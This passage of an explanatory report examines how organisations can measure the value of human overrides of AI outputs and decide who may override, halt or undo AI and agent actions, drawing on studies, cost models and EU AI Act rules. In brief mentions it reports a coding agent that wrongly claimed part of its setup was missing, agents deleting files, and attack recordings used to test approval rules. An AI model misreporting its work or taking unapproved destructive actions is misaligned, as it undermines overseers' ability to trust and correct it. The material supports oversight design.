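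The main weakness of seeding errors is that they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. An audit of accepted outputs can reveal this. If reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors and 120 real ones, there should be about 80 real errors among the outputs they accepted. If the estimate from the audit is 180, reviewers are catching only 40% of real errors, and the seeded ones were too easy. Reviewers may also pay more attention if they know about the test or if seeding makes errors unusually common. Someone also has to remove every seeded error that reviewers miss before it reaches a patient or customer.

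Reviewers did badly in a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

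The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not improve their final answers, but it showed that their accuracy without the AI held steady. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed changes in the system, 18 said yes.

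In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians' accuracy is also their catch rate. They caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin would have caught. In the first block, only one of the ten recommendations was wrong. An accuracy of 81% means that the physicians rejected nearly 10% of the right recommendations if they never caught the wrong one, and about 21% if they always caught it. The 5% in the earlier example would have been too low for this group.

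The trial also shows that value added can be misleading when an AI fails. The physicians' overrides subtracted about 9 percentage points of accuracy in the first block and added 58 in the last, even though they were making far more mistakes by then. The overrides looked valuable in the last block because the AI's recommendations were all wrong. But in the last three blocks, the physicians would have done better without the AI, so an organisation with an unreliable AI should also compare the final decisions with those of people working alone.

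Real failures may be easier or harder to notice. The reliability always fell in the same order. As an extra warning, the last block paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which makes it hard to know what caused the low accuracy. The physicians also lacked the other information they would have about a real patient, but they were not tired or short of time. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial elsewhere in medicine in which wrong advice also misled physicians trained in AI.

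### An accidental test at a child-welfare hotline

The child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score, much as if errors had been seeded deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been.

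Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the calls that the tool flagged for investigation by mistake, not much more than the 34% they declined among all flagged calls.

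The staff could still hear the call and read the original records, and many had learned to do the job before the tool existed, so they could find information that the faulty score had left out. Someone who sees only an AI's summary of a case would be much less likely to find it.

Unlike proper seeded errors, these were not random. In a later analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict which scores were wrong from other facts about the call. Calls with underestimated scores also tended to be riskier than others with the same correct score, so staff may have been responding to a worrying call without suspecting the score. They also found hints that a mistaken flag made staff more likely to investigate, but only 41 calls had one.

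### Blind comparison of both versions

Seeded errors measure reviewers' skill but don't show whether a particular edit helped. To find out, an organisation can show experts the AI's version and the edited version, unlabelled and in random order. The experts judge which is better and whether either contains a serious mistake.

Experts make mistakes too, and this hides part of any real difference. Suppose 70% of edits improve a report and 30% make it worse, and an expert picks the better version 75% of the time. The expert will prefer the edited version in only

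$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 60\%$$

of cases. Using several experts for each report reduces this problem, and measuring how often they agree shows how serious it is. Agreement is easier when the question is narrow. Zavattari and colleagues had people check, without seeing the original verdicts, whether an agent had asked an unnecessary question. Their agreement with the simulated overseer was 0.90 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

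A more serious weakness is that the experts may lack the reviewer's private information. If a lawyer deletes a paragraph because the client has already rejected that argument, an outside expert may prefer the version with the paragraph and so count a correction as a harmful override. Giving experts the reviewer's stated reason would help them judge such cases but would also reveal which version the reviewer wrote. One solution is to ask experts for a blind verdict first, then show them the reason and ask again. If the second verdict is much more favourable to the override, someone should check whether the reason is true.

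Blind comparison also tends to favour polished writing. An expert with ten minutes can easily see which report reads better, but may not notice that one cites a figure from the wrong year. So the experts should check a few important facts against the sources, even if that means comparing fewer reports.

### Later signs of success or failure

Some errors are eventually discovered, as when programmers undo a change to the code, a customer complains, or an accountant finds that a report used the wrong total. These signs are easy to collect and come from real use, but they may take months to appear, and many errors never produce one. Programmers may also undo good code because the company has dropped a feature.

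Refused outputs leave no later signs, since nobody used them. For edited outputs, the signs don't show what would have happened without the edit. As with forecasts, unedited outputs are a poor comparison, because reviewers probably edit the riskier code.

When a hotline call is investigated, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case, which gives a useful later sign of whether the call needed investigation. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to a case, compared with 15% of the others. This is good evidence that staff were right to investigate many of the underestimated calls. But the calls that staff screened out have the selective-labels problem, because nobody visited those families.

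An organisation can make later signs more informative by deciding in advance which ones count and how long to wait. It should also look equally hard for problems in edited and unedited outputs. If senior programmers edit the most important code and then watch it closely, they will find more of its bugs.

### Recording who introduced and who caught each error

A single agent task may involve hundreds of messages and several chances to notice the same mistake. For *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept complete records of three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist guided a lead agent and several specialist agents, which ran the X-ray equipment, analysed the results and chose where to measure next. Another AI system then read the messages and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

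The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own. The scientist caught another participant's error in 18% of corrections in the first and third experiments and 8% in the second. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant. Counting only the scientist's interventions would therefore have missed most of the error correction, including the agents' corrections of the scientist, who once gave a value wrong by a factor of ten.

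The record also shows a problem that the scientist noticed and the agents missed. In the third experiment, the scientist set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and an agent found and fixed the fault in the code.

These logs include only errors that someone caught, so they can't give a catch rate without an audit of the rest. They also depend partly on interpretation. A human annotator who checked a sample of these histories, including who deserved credit for each step, agreed completely with 62% to 86% of them. The three experiments had the same scientist and the same type of agents, so another team might divide the work very differently.

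### Replaying a blocked action

If an overseer stops an agent from deleting 400 files, an engineer can restore a copy of the system from just before the interruption and let the agent continue there. The copy shows whether the agent would have deleted anything important. This method comes closer than the other substitutes to showing what the override prevented.

The replay should continue past the blocked action, because the agent might have corrected its own mistake. In the X-ray experiments, the lead agent caught its own error in 16% to 29% of all corrections. If the agent would have restored the files a minute later, the interruption prevented much less harm than it seemed to. Agents can also behave differently each time, so several replays are needed. If the agent destroys important files in three replays out of 20, the interruption avoided a risk of about 15%, with a wide margin of error.

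A replay is only as accurate as the copy it runs on. Before using it to judge blocked actions, the engineer should replay some actions that people allowed and check that the results match the record. Zavattari and colleagues made a similar check and found that their own test program sometimes added an extra word to the agent's answer, making right answers look wrong. The original agent therefore seemed worse than it was, which made every attempt to improve it look better.

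A test system can't reproduce every consequence of an action. It can hold an email that the agent tried to send, but it can't show how the recipient would have replied. Luthra and colleagues point out that measuring a physical sample can change it permanently, so an experimenter can't always return to an earlier state. A safe copy works best for code and files, and much less well for negotiations or laboratory work. If people reversed an action instead of blocking it, a replay is often unnecessary because the log shows what the action did before the reversal. How much more harm it would have done remains uncertain.

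### When an AI helps the reviewer

As AI outputs get longer, reviewers increasingly use AI to help check them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, from October 2026, suggests that this help can weaken reviewers' judgement when it matters most. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets, with tasks that included spotting lies by an AI, checking facts and identifying unsafe plans.

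The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on questions Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help. On questions Gemini got wrong alone, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help.

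The study's percentages can be turned into corrections and harmful overrides by supposing that the group's answer always replaced the AI's.

| Per 1,000 questions | Group right, AI wrong | Group wrong, AI right | Net effect of using the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 127 | 155 | −28 |
| Sonnet's help | 71 | 107 | −36 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 132 | 142 | −10 |
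| Gemini's help | 80 | 69 | +11 |

With Gemini's help, people made 52 fewer corrections but also 73 fewer harmful overrides, so the net effect improved. Fewer corrections are therefore not always a bad sign. But an average like this can hide a serious loss. In one dataset, the groups missed about 10% of the unsafe plans without help and 19% or 15% with it, depending on the method, even though they got better at recognising safe plans.

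People also had trouble using the alternatives that Sonnet listed. In the lie-detection dataset, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they were not deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers may have come with more convincing reasons.

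These comparisons are not a randomised trial, because the researchers collected each condition in a separate study and the records don't show that participants were randomly assigned. The "AI wrong" questions are those the model got wrong in a separate test, where it could sometimes search the web, so participants didn't always see the same wrong answer. A drop is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain.

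The researchers found two mistakes in their own data that other evaluators could easily repeat. On one dataset, they had included older ratings in the group without help, which gave it about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this was enough to reverse the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, their software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because of their format, but almost none of the answers from people who had Gemini's help. Anyone who compares reviewers under different conditions should check that each condition has the same number of votes per question and a similar share of unusable answers.

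### What the pooled experiments found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave some reason to hope that people would add more to generated text than to other AI outputs. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations when choosing between options, but better by 0.19 when creating something. However, only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023, possibly because newer systems were easier to work with.

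Later evidence did not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The earlier figures were 0.64 and 0.23. Given the margins of error, the loss of 0.35 may be no larger than the earlier 0.23, but it comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

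Health-care research has found similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

The new average still can't show whether people improve the text an AI writes for them. It mixes very different tasks and measures, including both speed and quality, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. The largest gap is in the experiments, because only 171 of the 1,955 results that *AutoAnalysis* collected included a measurement of the AI working alone. The other 91% compare people working with AI only to people working without it, so they can't show whether overrides add or subtract value.

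## Deciding who may override, on which cases and how far

Once an organisation has counted its corrections and harmful overrides, it can decide where to grant *override authority*, the permission to override. People should have it where the errors they correct save more than their harmful overrides and their reviewing time cost. The net gain is

$$G = Cs - Hh - Nk,$$

where $C$ is the number of corrections and $s$ the saving from each, $H$ the number of harmful overrides and $h$ the cost of each, and $N$ the number of cases people review at a cost of $k$ each. The comparison is with accepting every recommendation unread.

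In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, people made 35 corrections and 45 harmful overrides. If a correction gains as much as a harmful override loses, the overrides lose 10 units overall, before the cost of review. If a correction gains four times as much as a harmful override loses, the overrides gain 4 × 35 − 45 = 95 units. They break even when that ratio is 45/35, or about 1.3.

If a harmful override costs £100 and a correction saves £400, the overrides save a net £9,500, or £9.50 for each of the 1,000 cases. A reviewer who costs £30 an hour can therefore spend up to 19 minutes on each case before the review costs more than it saves.

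The same rule applies to a single override, which is worth making if its chance of being right is above $h/(s+h)$. That threshold is 50% when $s = h$ and 20% when $s = 4h$. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a similar result for people who share control of a robot. Under simple assumptions, the threshold for a human override depends only on the ratio of the two costs of switching control. Reviewers who don't know the costs may be using the wrong threshold. If they override only when they are fairly sure, telling them that missed errors are expensive will change how often they override, and the old counts of 35 and 45 will no longer apply.

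The log doesn't show what the cost ratio should be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where to set the threshold for a "high risk" score is a question of values. How much worse one mistake is than the other is also a question of values, and an organisation should decide it before it sees whose overrides would pass.

### Authority by direction

In a yes-or-no task, a ratio of four to one can't apply to every override. Suppose an AI recommends whether to pay or hold each invoice. Paying a fake invoice costs £400 on average, and holding a genuine one costs £100. Overriding the AI to hold an invoice saves £400 if right and loses £100 if wrong, so these overrides must be right more than 20% of the time to save money on average. Overriding it to pay an invoice reverses those amounts, so those overrides must be right more than 80% of the time.

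Here is one way the 80 overrides in the example could divide.

| Override | Corrections | Harmful overrides | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an invoice the AI would pay | 25 | 35 | +£6,500 |
| Pay an invoice the AI would hold | 10 | 10 | −£3,000 |

Only the holds save money, even though they have the lower success rate. Before review costs, the company would gain £3,500 by allowing both kinds of override and £6,500 by allowing only holds.

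Some public services require a person to make any refusal, and they adopted this rule without waiting for data. In *AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, the system may queue cases for a person but "may not reject anyone on its own," because some mistakes waste a trip while others deprive a person of aid. In Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications, officers make all the refusals, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026). The government's impact assessment adds that officers don't see the system's analysis, so they can't copy it.

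### Authority by person, type of case and size

If only one bail judge in ten beats the algorithm, a court could in theory let that judge override freely and restrict the rest. The earlier estimates for two planners, which allowed for luck, support giving Ben authority to override, but Ana's ten overrides are too few to decide whether she should have it. She could still propose overrides for Ben to approve, which would keep adding to her record. If she were removed from the process, she would have no way to earn authority later.

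Assigning override authority by type of case is easier to explain to staff because it doesn't rank them. The car-parts retailer could have let merchants overrule the tool on growth-stage products and followed the tool on the rest. The types must depend on facts that people know before the decision, so "cases where the model is wrong" can't be one of them, even though it would be ideal.

A limit on the size of overrides can be a maximum or a minimum. A maximum prevents the most damaging mistakes, but in the forecasting record larger adjustments did better on average than small ones, so a strict maximum would have blocked many of the most useful. A minimum saves the time people spend on changes too small to matter, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate. A planner who wants to add 3% may add 5% to meet the minimum. People may also get around a maximum by making repeated changes, such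 as raising a forecast by 10% twice, so the system should measure each change from the original recommendation.

An organisation can also limit how many overrides each person makes, as the vending-machine retailer did with good results.

### The danger of too many categories

Combining these limits soon produces more categories than the data can support. Ten people, five types of case, and two directions and two sizes of override make 200 combinations. If 10,000 recommendations lead to 800 overrides, each combination has four on average.

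Suppose each of the 200 combinations has four overrides, and every override has the same 44% chance of being a correction. About 45 combinations will still have at least three corrections out of four. A manager who granted authority to those 45 would be rewarding luck, and the success rate of those combinations would fall back to 44% the following year.

It is safer to choose a few categories in advance, each for a reason. The direction of the override is a good first choice because mistakes in each direction have different consequences. Estimates for small categories can be pulled towards the average of similar categories, as with estimates for individuals. The organisation should check its choices on later cases before relying on them.

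The next table applies the rule to a year of invoices, using the same costs and £5 for each review. An audit of payments and holds established which overrides were right.

| Override | Cases reviewed | Corrections | Harmful overrides | Gain before review costs | Gain after review costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, new supplier | 2,000 | 60 | 70 | +£17,000 | +£7,000 | Allow |
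| Hold, regular supplier | 4,000 | 40 | 90 | +£7,000 | −£13,000 | Allow, but stop routine review |
| Pay, regular supplier | 1,000 | 150 | 10 | +£11,000 | +£6,000 | Allow |
| Pay, new supplier | 500 | 30 | 20 | −£5,000 | −£7,500 | Withdraw |
| Pay, overseas supplier | 40 | 3 | 0 | +£300 | +£100 | Allow for now, with a second approval |

Holding payments to regular suppliers helps, but not enough to justify reading 4,000 invoices. Staff should keep the power to hold these payments and use it when they learn of a problem, such as when a supplier calls to report a hacked email account. For new suppliers, 60% of the decisions to pay were right, below the 80% needed.

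The three overseas payments are very weak evidence that such overrides are safe. Even if 60% of them were harmful, three in a row would turn out well about 6% of the time. It would take 14 good outcomes in a row to be reasonably confident that fewer than 20% are harmful. Until then, a second approval is a precaution that adds little work, because there are so few cases.

The overrides in the five rows lost £7,400 in total, and a company that looked only at that figure might abolish human review. Following the decisions in the last column would instead gain about £13,000 in a similar year, or probably somewhat less, because luck may explain part of the results in the better rows.

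### Rare disasters

Average value added can't show what a seldom-used emergency stop is worth. Suppose operators at a chemical plant can stop an AI control system. They stop it unnecessarily five times a year, at £20,000 a time. The system also has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost £50 million, and the operators would stop it in time in 60% of cases. The power to stop it is worth

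$$0.05 \times 0.6 \times £50\text{ million} = £1.5\text{ million}$$

a year, against £100,000 for the false alarms. Yet three years of records will most likely contain no dangerous failure at all (the chance is 86%), so they will show 15 harmful overrides, no corrections and a loss of £300,000.

More data will not pin down the risk in any reasonable time, because even ten years without a dangerous failure would be compatible with a risk as high as 26% a year. But the plant only needs to know whether a dangerous failure is likely more than once in 300 years, since above that rate the stop is worth keeping at these costs. Engineers can judge that much more easily than they can estimate an exact figure.

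The plant can run drills with simulated failures to measure how well operators would use the stop. Near misses provide some evidence about the risk. The plant should write down its estimates and the reasons for them, because anyone can defend any power by imagining a large enough disaster.

### Halting and substituting

Stopping an AI's output takes less knowledge than replacing it. A pharmacist may notice that a dose looks wrong without knowing the right one. Suppose reviewers object to 100 recommendations, 60 of which are wrong. If they substitute their own answers, 35 of the final answers are wrong. If they can only stop the output and pass the case to a specialist, at £20 per case, five are wrong.

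| What happens to the 100 cases | Wrong answers | Total cost if an error costs £40 | Total cost if an error costs £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation stands | 60 | £2,400 | £12,000 |
| The reviewer substitutes an answer | 35 | £1,400 | £7,000 |
| The reviewer halts and a specialist decides | 5 | £2,200 | £3,000 |

Halting a case is better than substituting a decision when an error costs more than about £67. Below that, the specialist's fee exceeds the value of the extra accuracy. An organisation could therefore let every reviewer halt a case but allow substitution only when a mistake would be cheap or the reviewer has a good record.

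When an AI works in steps, an override can also affect everything that follows. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect in medical AI. The researchers find the first serious failure in a recorded case and restart the system from that point several times. In one version the system receives only a rejection, and in another it receives a correction with clinical content. A judge who doesn't know which version is which then scores whether the system repaired the error and what it did next. An organisation could run the same comparison on its own cases before deciding whether reviewers need the power to supply their own answer or only to reject the AI's.

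Supervisors have options besides stopping an agent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it, and later wrongly reported that part of the setup was missing. After the first mistake, a supervisor could have taken over, checked the agent's later claims more closely or let it continue. A grant of authority to take over should also name who decides when to hand control back.

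### Whether anyone can undo the action

A person needs the authority to stop an irreversible action before it happens, because overriding it afterwards is useless. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo. About 62% of the tools were in the lowest class, which includes reading data. About 21% were in the highest, which includes sending information to outsiders. An organisation can delete a message, but the people who have read it still know what it said.

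Under their test, a change is fully reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state completely, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even with a backup, restoring an old file may erase a colleague's later work.

Waghmare and Sufi then applied a rule based on these classes to recordings of agents at work. The rule would have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 recordings of successful attacks, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have done so in 18. In 1,209 harmless recordings, it would have required 1,904 approvals, barely more than the simpler rule's 1,895. But it covered the 11 extra attacks only because it treated web visits as possible leaks. The classes are also uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 of the ratings matched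 the original ones.

Reversibility is also different from severity. A bank can refund a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

People's overrides should also be judged by how easily they can be reversed. An accounts clerk who holds an invoice can release it the next day, while one who pays a fraudster may never recover the money. This is another reason to grant the power to hold more freely than the power to pay. But pausing isn't always the reversible choice, because it can cause a missed deadline or stop an agent halfway through moving a database.

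### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats overriding an AI system's output and halting the system as separate powers. In the European Commission's text, current to 27 July 2026, point 4(d) covers overriding an output "in any particular situation", and point 4(e) covers interrupting the system so that it halts "in a safe state". The people who oversee a high-risk system must have both powers "as appropriate and proportionate".

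The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

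The Act calls organisations that use a high-risk system *deployers*. The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version that predates the July amendments, lets them organise their own staff for oversight, but requires them to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article gives every employee the power to override. A deployer can choose the overseers, and could probably require a second approval before an overseer's own answer takes effect, as long as the overseer can refuse the AI's output in the meantime.

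A cap on the number of overrides would be harder to defend under Article 14, because someone who had reached it could no longer override "in any particular situation". The vending-machine retailer's cap would not raise this problem, since restocking vending machines isn't a high-risk use. Withdrawing the power from everyone because their overrides had reduced accuracy would conflict with the article's plain wording. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override, not merely one who is present.

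Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system logs under their control for at least six months. Some outcomes, such as loan defaults, can take longer than that to appear, so an organisation that wants to measure the value of its overrides will often have to keep records for longer, within the limits of data-protection law.

### Keeping human authority at some cost in accuracy

With equal costs, the overrides in the 1,000-case example lose ten right decisions. Some people would accept that loss for reasons other than accuracy.

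One argument for letting people override is that when a decision harms someone, a person should have to answer for it. Critics usually reply that a hurried reviewer is accountable in name only. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many. It adds that, to have real authority, overseers should know that they may override, train on cases where the AI is wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing things down.

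Those conditions are often not met. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The official description emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that the description can't show whether caseworkers are short of time or have to justify each disagreement with the tool in writing to quality-control staff. In such an office, it might be more honest to hold the managers accountable, since they chose the tool and set the workload.

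Another argument is that people more readily accept a decision, or are right to, when another person has considered their individual case. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) presents individualised justice as a moral reason to prefer human judgement. But it also finds that simple decision trees with a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions, so a hearing before a judge may be less individual than it looks. It may also be less fair, since *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention.

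The case for contestability is harder to rebut. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that patients and clinicians must be able to have a person review the AI's output before anyone acts on it, however well the system performs. Allowing such reviews need not reduce accuracy much. People who have been wrongly refused by a system have a reason to appeal and may know facts that the model lacked, so appeals should contain an unusually high share of real errors. The main weakness is that the people with the least time or knowledge may never appeal. An organisation could partly make up for this by also reviewing a random sample of refusals.

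A possible "skilling effect" in repeated trials suggests that people who never override may lose the ability to notice when the model fails. That is a good reason for regular practice, which staff can get without affecting real decisions by working through past cases with the AI's answer hidden. Their results also show whether their skills are declining.

These arguments support a power to stop the system and a right to human review more strongly than they support letting every employee replace any recommendation. An organisation that still wants the broader power should state the resulting loss of accuracy, which in the example is one right decision in every hundred.

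### Why authority needs an expiry date

A record of overrides applies only to the model version that people were overriding. If a new model halves the error rate in the 1,000-case example and people remain just as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, the break-even cost ratio rises from about 1.3 to 2.7.

Models are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, or growing tenfold in a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than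 10%, but the lengths themselves were much less certain.

An organisation can't tell from the trend how fast the AI is improving at the organisation's own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in real work than benchmark extrapolations imply, and slower growth at OpenAI. Both sides of this dispute have reason to want new measurements from each workplace.

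Those measurements are still needed when a new system performs strikingly well. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that its diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study compares AI alone with physicians alone, so it doesn't show whether physicians' overrides would improve on the system's diagnoses. To do so in the hard cases, physicians would have to be nearly five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to replace a right one with a wrong one.

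The comparison also left out the specialists who would normally handle such cases. It was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what would happen to patients, though Microsoft plans a hospital study. *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. A hospital that replaced the model could therefore change the value of its doctors' overrides without changing anything the doctors see on the screen.

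Authority to override should expire when the model changes, or after a fixed period such as six months if that comes sooner. The organization should then decide whether to renew the authority rather than remove it automatically. Until it decides, people can still halt a case, but they need a second approval to substitute their own decision for the model's recommendation.

An engineer can still use the old log by running the new model on the stored cases and counting how many of the 35 corrected cases it now gets right. If it gets 28 right, at most seven of the old corrections would still be useful. The engineer should also check the cases the old model got right, because the new one may get some of them wrong. The replay can't show how people will respond to the new model's recommendations.

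Frequent model updates also limit how finely an organisation can divide authority. A team that makes 80 overrides a month will have 480 after six months, enough to estimate the share of corrections to within about 4 or 5 percentage points if the overrides are independent. If they are divided evenly among ten categories, the margin for each category grows to about 14 points, and a new model may have replaced the old one by then.

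## Designing the override step

After deciding who may override, an organisation has to decide what information to request from that person and how the system will use it. Researchers have tested some of the options much better than others. In this table, "laboratory" includes online experiments, and "inferred" means that the idea follows from past forecasting results but has not been tested in its own trial.

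| Design choice | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size for a change | Inferred | Blocks some useful changes |
| Second approval in the direction with the worse record | Inferred | Approvers' time |
| Cap on the number of changes | Field, randomised | Loses some good overrides |
| Cap on the size of changes | Laboratory | Blocks the largest corrections |
| Automatic shrinking | Field data, analysed afterwards | Invites exaggeration |
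| Asking only for what people judge well | Field data, plus an online experiment on time | Works poorly for events without precedent |
| Separate judgements, combined by a rule | Existing experiments, recombined | A second person in many cases |
| Written reasons | Inferred | Makes accepting the easier option |
| Feedback with a benchmark | Field, not randomised | May raise agreement without improving decisions |
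| Showing a prediction without a recommendation | Field, natural experiment | People set their own thresholds |
| Paying for accuracy | Laboratory | Requires known outcomes |

### Limits on the change itself

A minimum size for changes can easily block the wrong ones. Fildes and colleagues report that the median upward adjustment at the three manufacturers was 20.2% of the original forecast, and the median downward adjustment was 13.8%. A minimum of 15% would have blocked more than half of the downward adjustments, which improved accuracy on average, and fewer than half of the upward ones. A percentage minimum also applies equally to a product that sells 20 units and one that sells 20,000. It would be better to set the minimum in units or money, separately for each direction. Even then, it saves little time unless people also stop reviewing the products it covers, because most of the work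 is deciding whether to make a change.

Fildes and Goodwin think that banning upward adjustments would be unrealistic in most companies. They recommend making them more carefully, and only with better market information. Requiring a second approval is one way to enforce that, but the manufacturers raised 4,013 of their 10,328 forecasts, so approving every increase would have meant reviewing 39% of all forecasts. A company could limit the rule to its most important products. The approver should probably come from outside sales and marketing, because a colleague who shares the planner's hopes for a sales promotion is unlikely to question them.

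Caps on the number of overrides have the strongest support, from the randomised trial at the vending-machine retailer. The evidence on caps on the size of each override is older and comes from experiments. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people, mostly young adults, to forecast pupils' ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

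A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could change them by up to 10 or 5 points and 68% of those limited to 2 points. People who could make adjustments forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

An override can be useful even if it adds no information, because people are more likely to accept a good model when they can make small changes to its recommendations. This benefit depends on people being free to reject the model altogether, so it is smaller where a recommendation takes effect unless someone changes it. If the size of changes is tightly capped, people also need a way to exceed the cap for urgent news, such as a strike, with a second person's approval.

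Fildes and colleagues found gains from automatically shrinking planners' changes, but they used old forecasts, so the planners had no chance to react. If people accept a model partly because they feel in control, they may resent software that quietly cuts their changes. The screen should show both the number the planner entered and the number the system will use.

### Asking people only for what they judge well

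A company can also change what it asks planners to judge. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) draws on two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions. Planners were good at judging whether a forecast should go up or down, and how far to lower it, but bad at judging how far to raise it. The paper's method relies on the judgments planners make well, avoids those they make badly, and otherwise keeps their involvement to a minimum. It performed about as well as more traditional methods, and in an online experiment it reduced planning time by 38%.

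The many wrong-direction adjustments at the four companies don't contradict the finding about direction, since random swings in sales can also produce them.

If the 38% saving carried over, the pharmaceutical company would free about 30 of the 80 person-hours it spent on review meetings each month. That estimate is optimistic, since people working alone online don't have to reach agreement with the sales department. Still, getting similar accuracy for less work is an improvement.

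Walton College's *Using automation as a tool in forecasting* describes a related method called Human-Guided Learning. People flag special events that the model doesn't account for, and the software calculates how much to adjust for them. The method did very well but was not the most accurate.

Asking planners for an event instead of a number could also prevent double counting. When a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 120, the software has no record of the reason. If the planner enters "discount, 4 to 10 May", the software can check whether the model has already included that discount. Such a check would have helped the grocery planners who adjusted for discounts twice.

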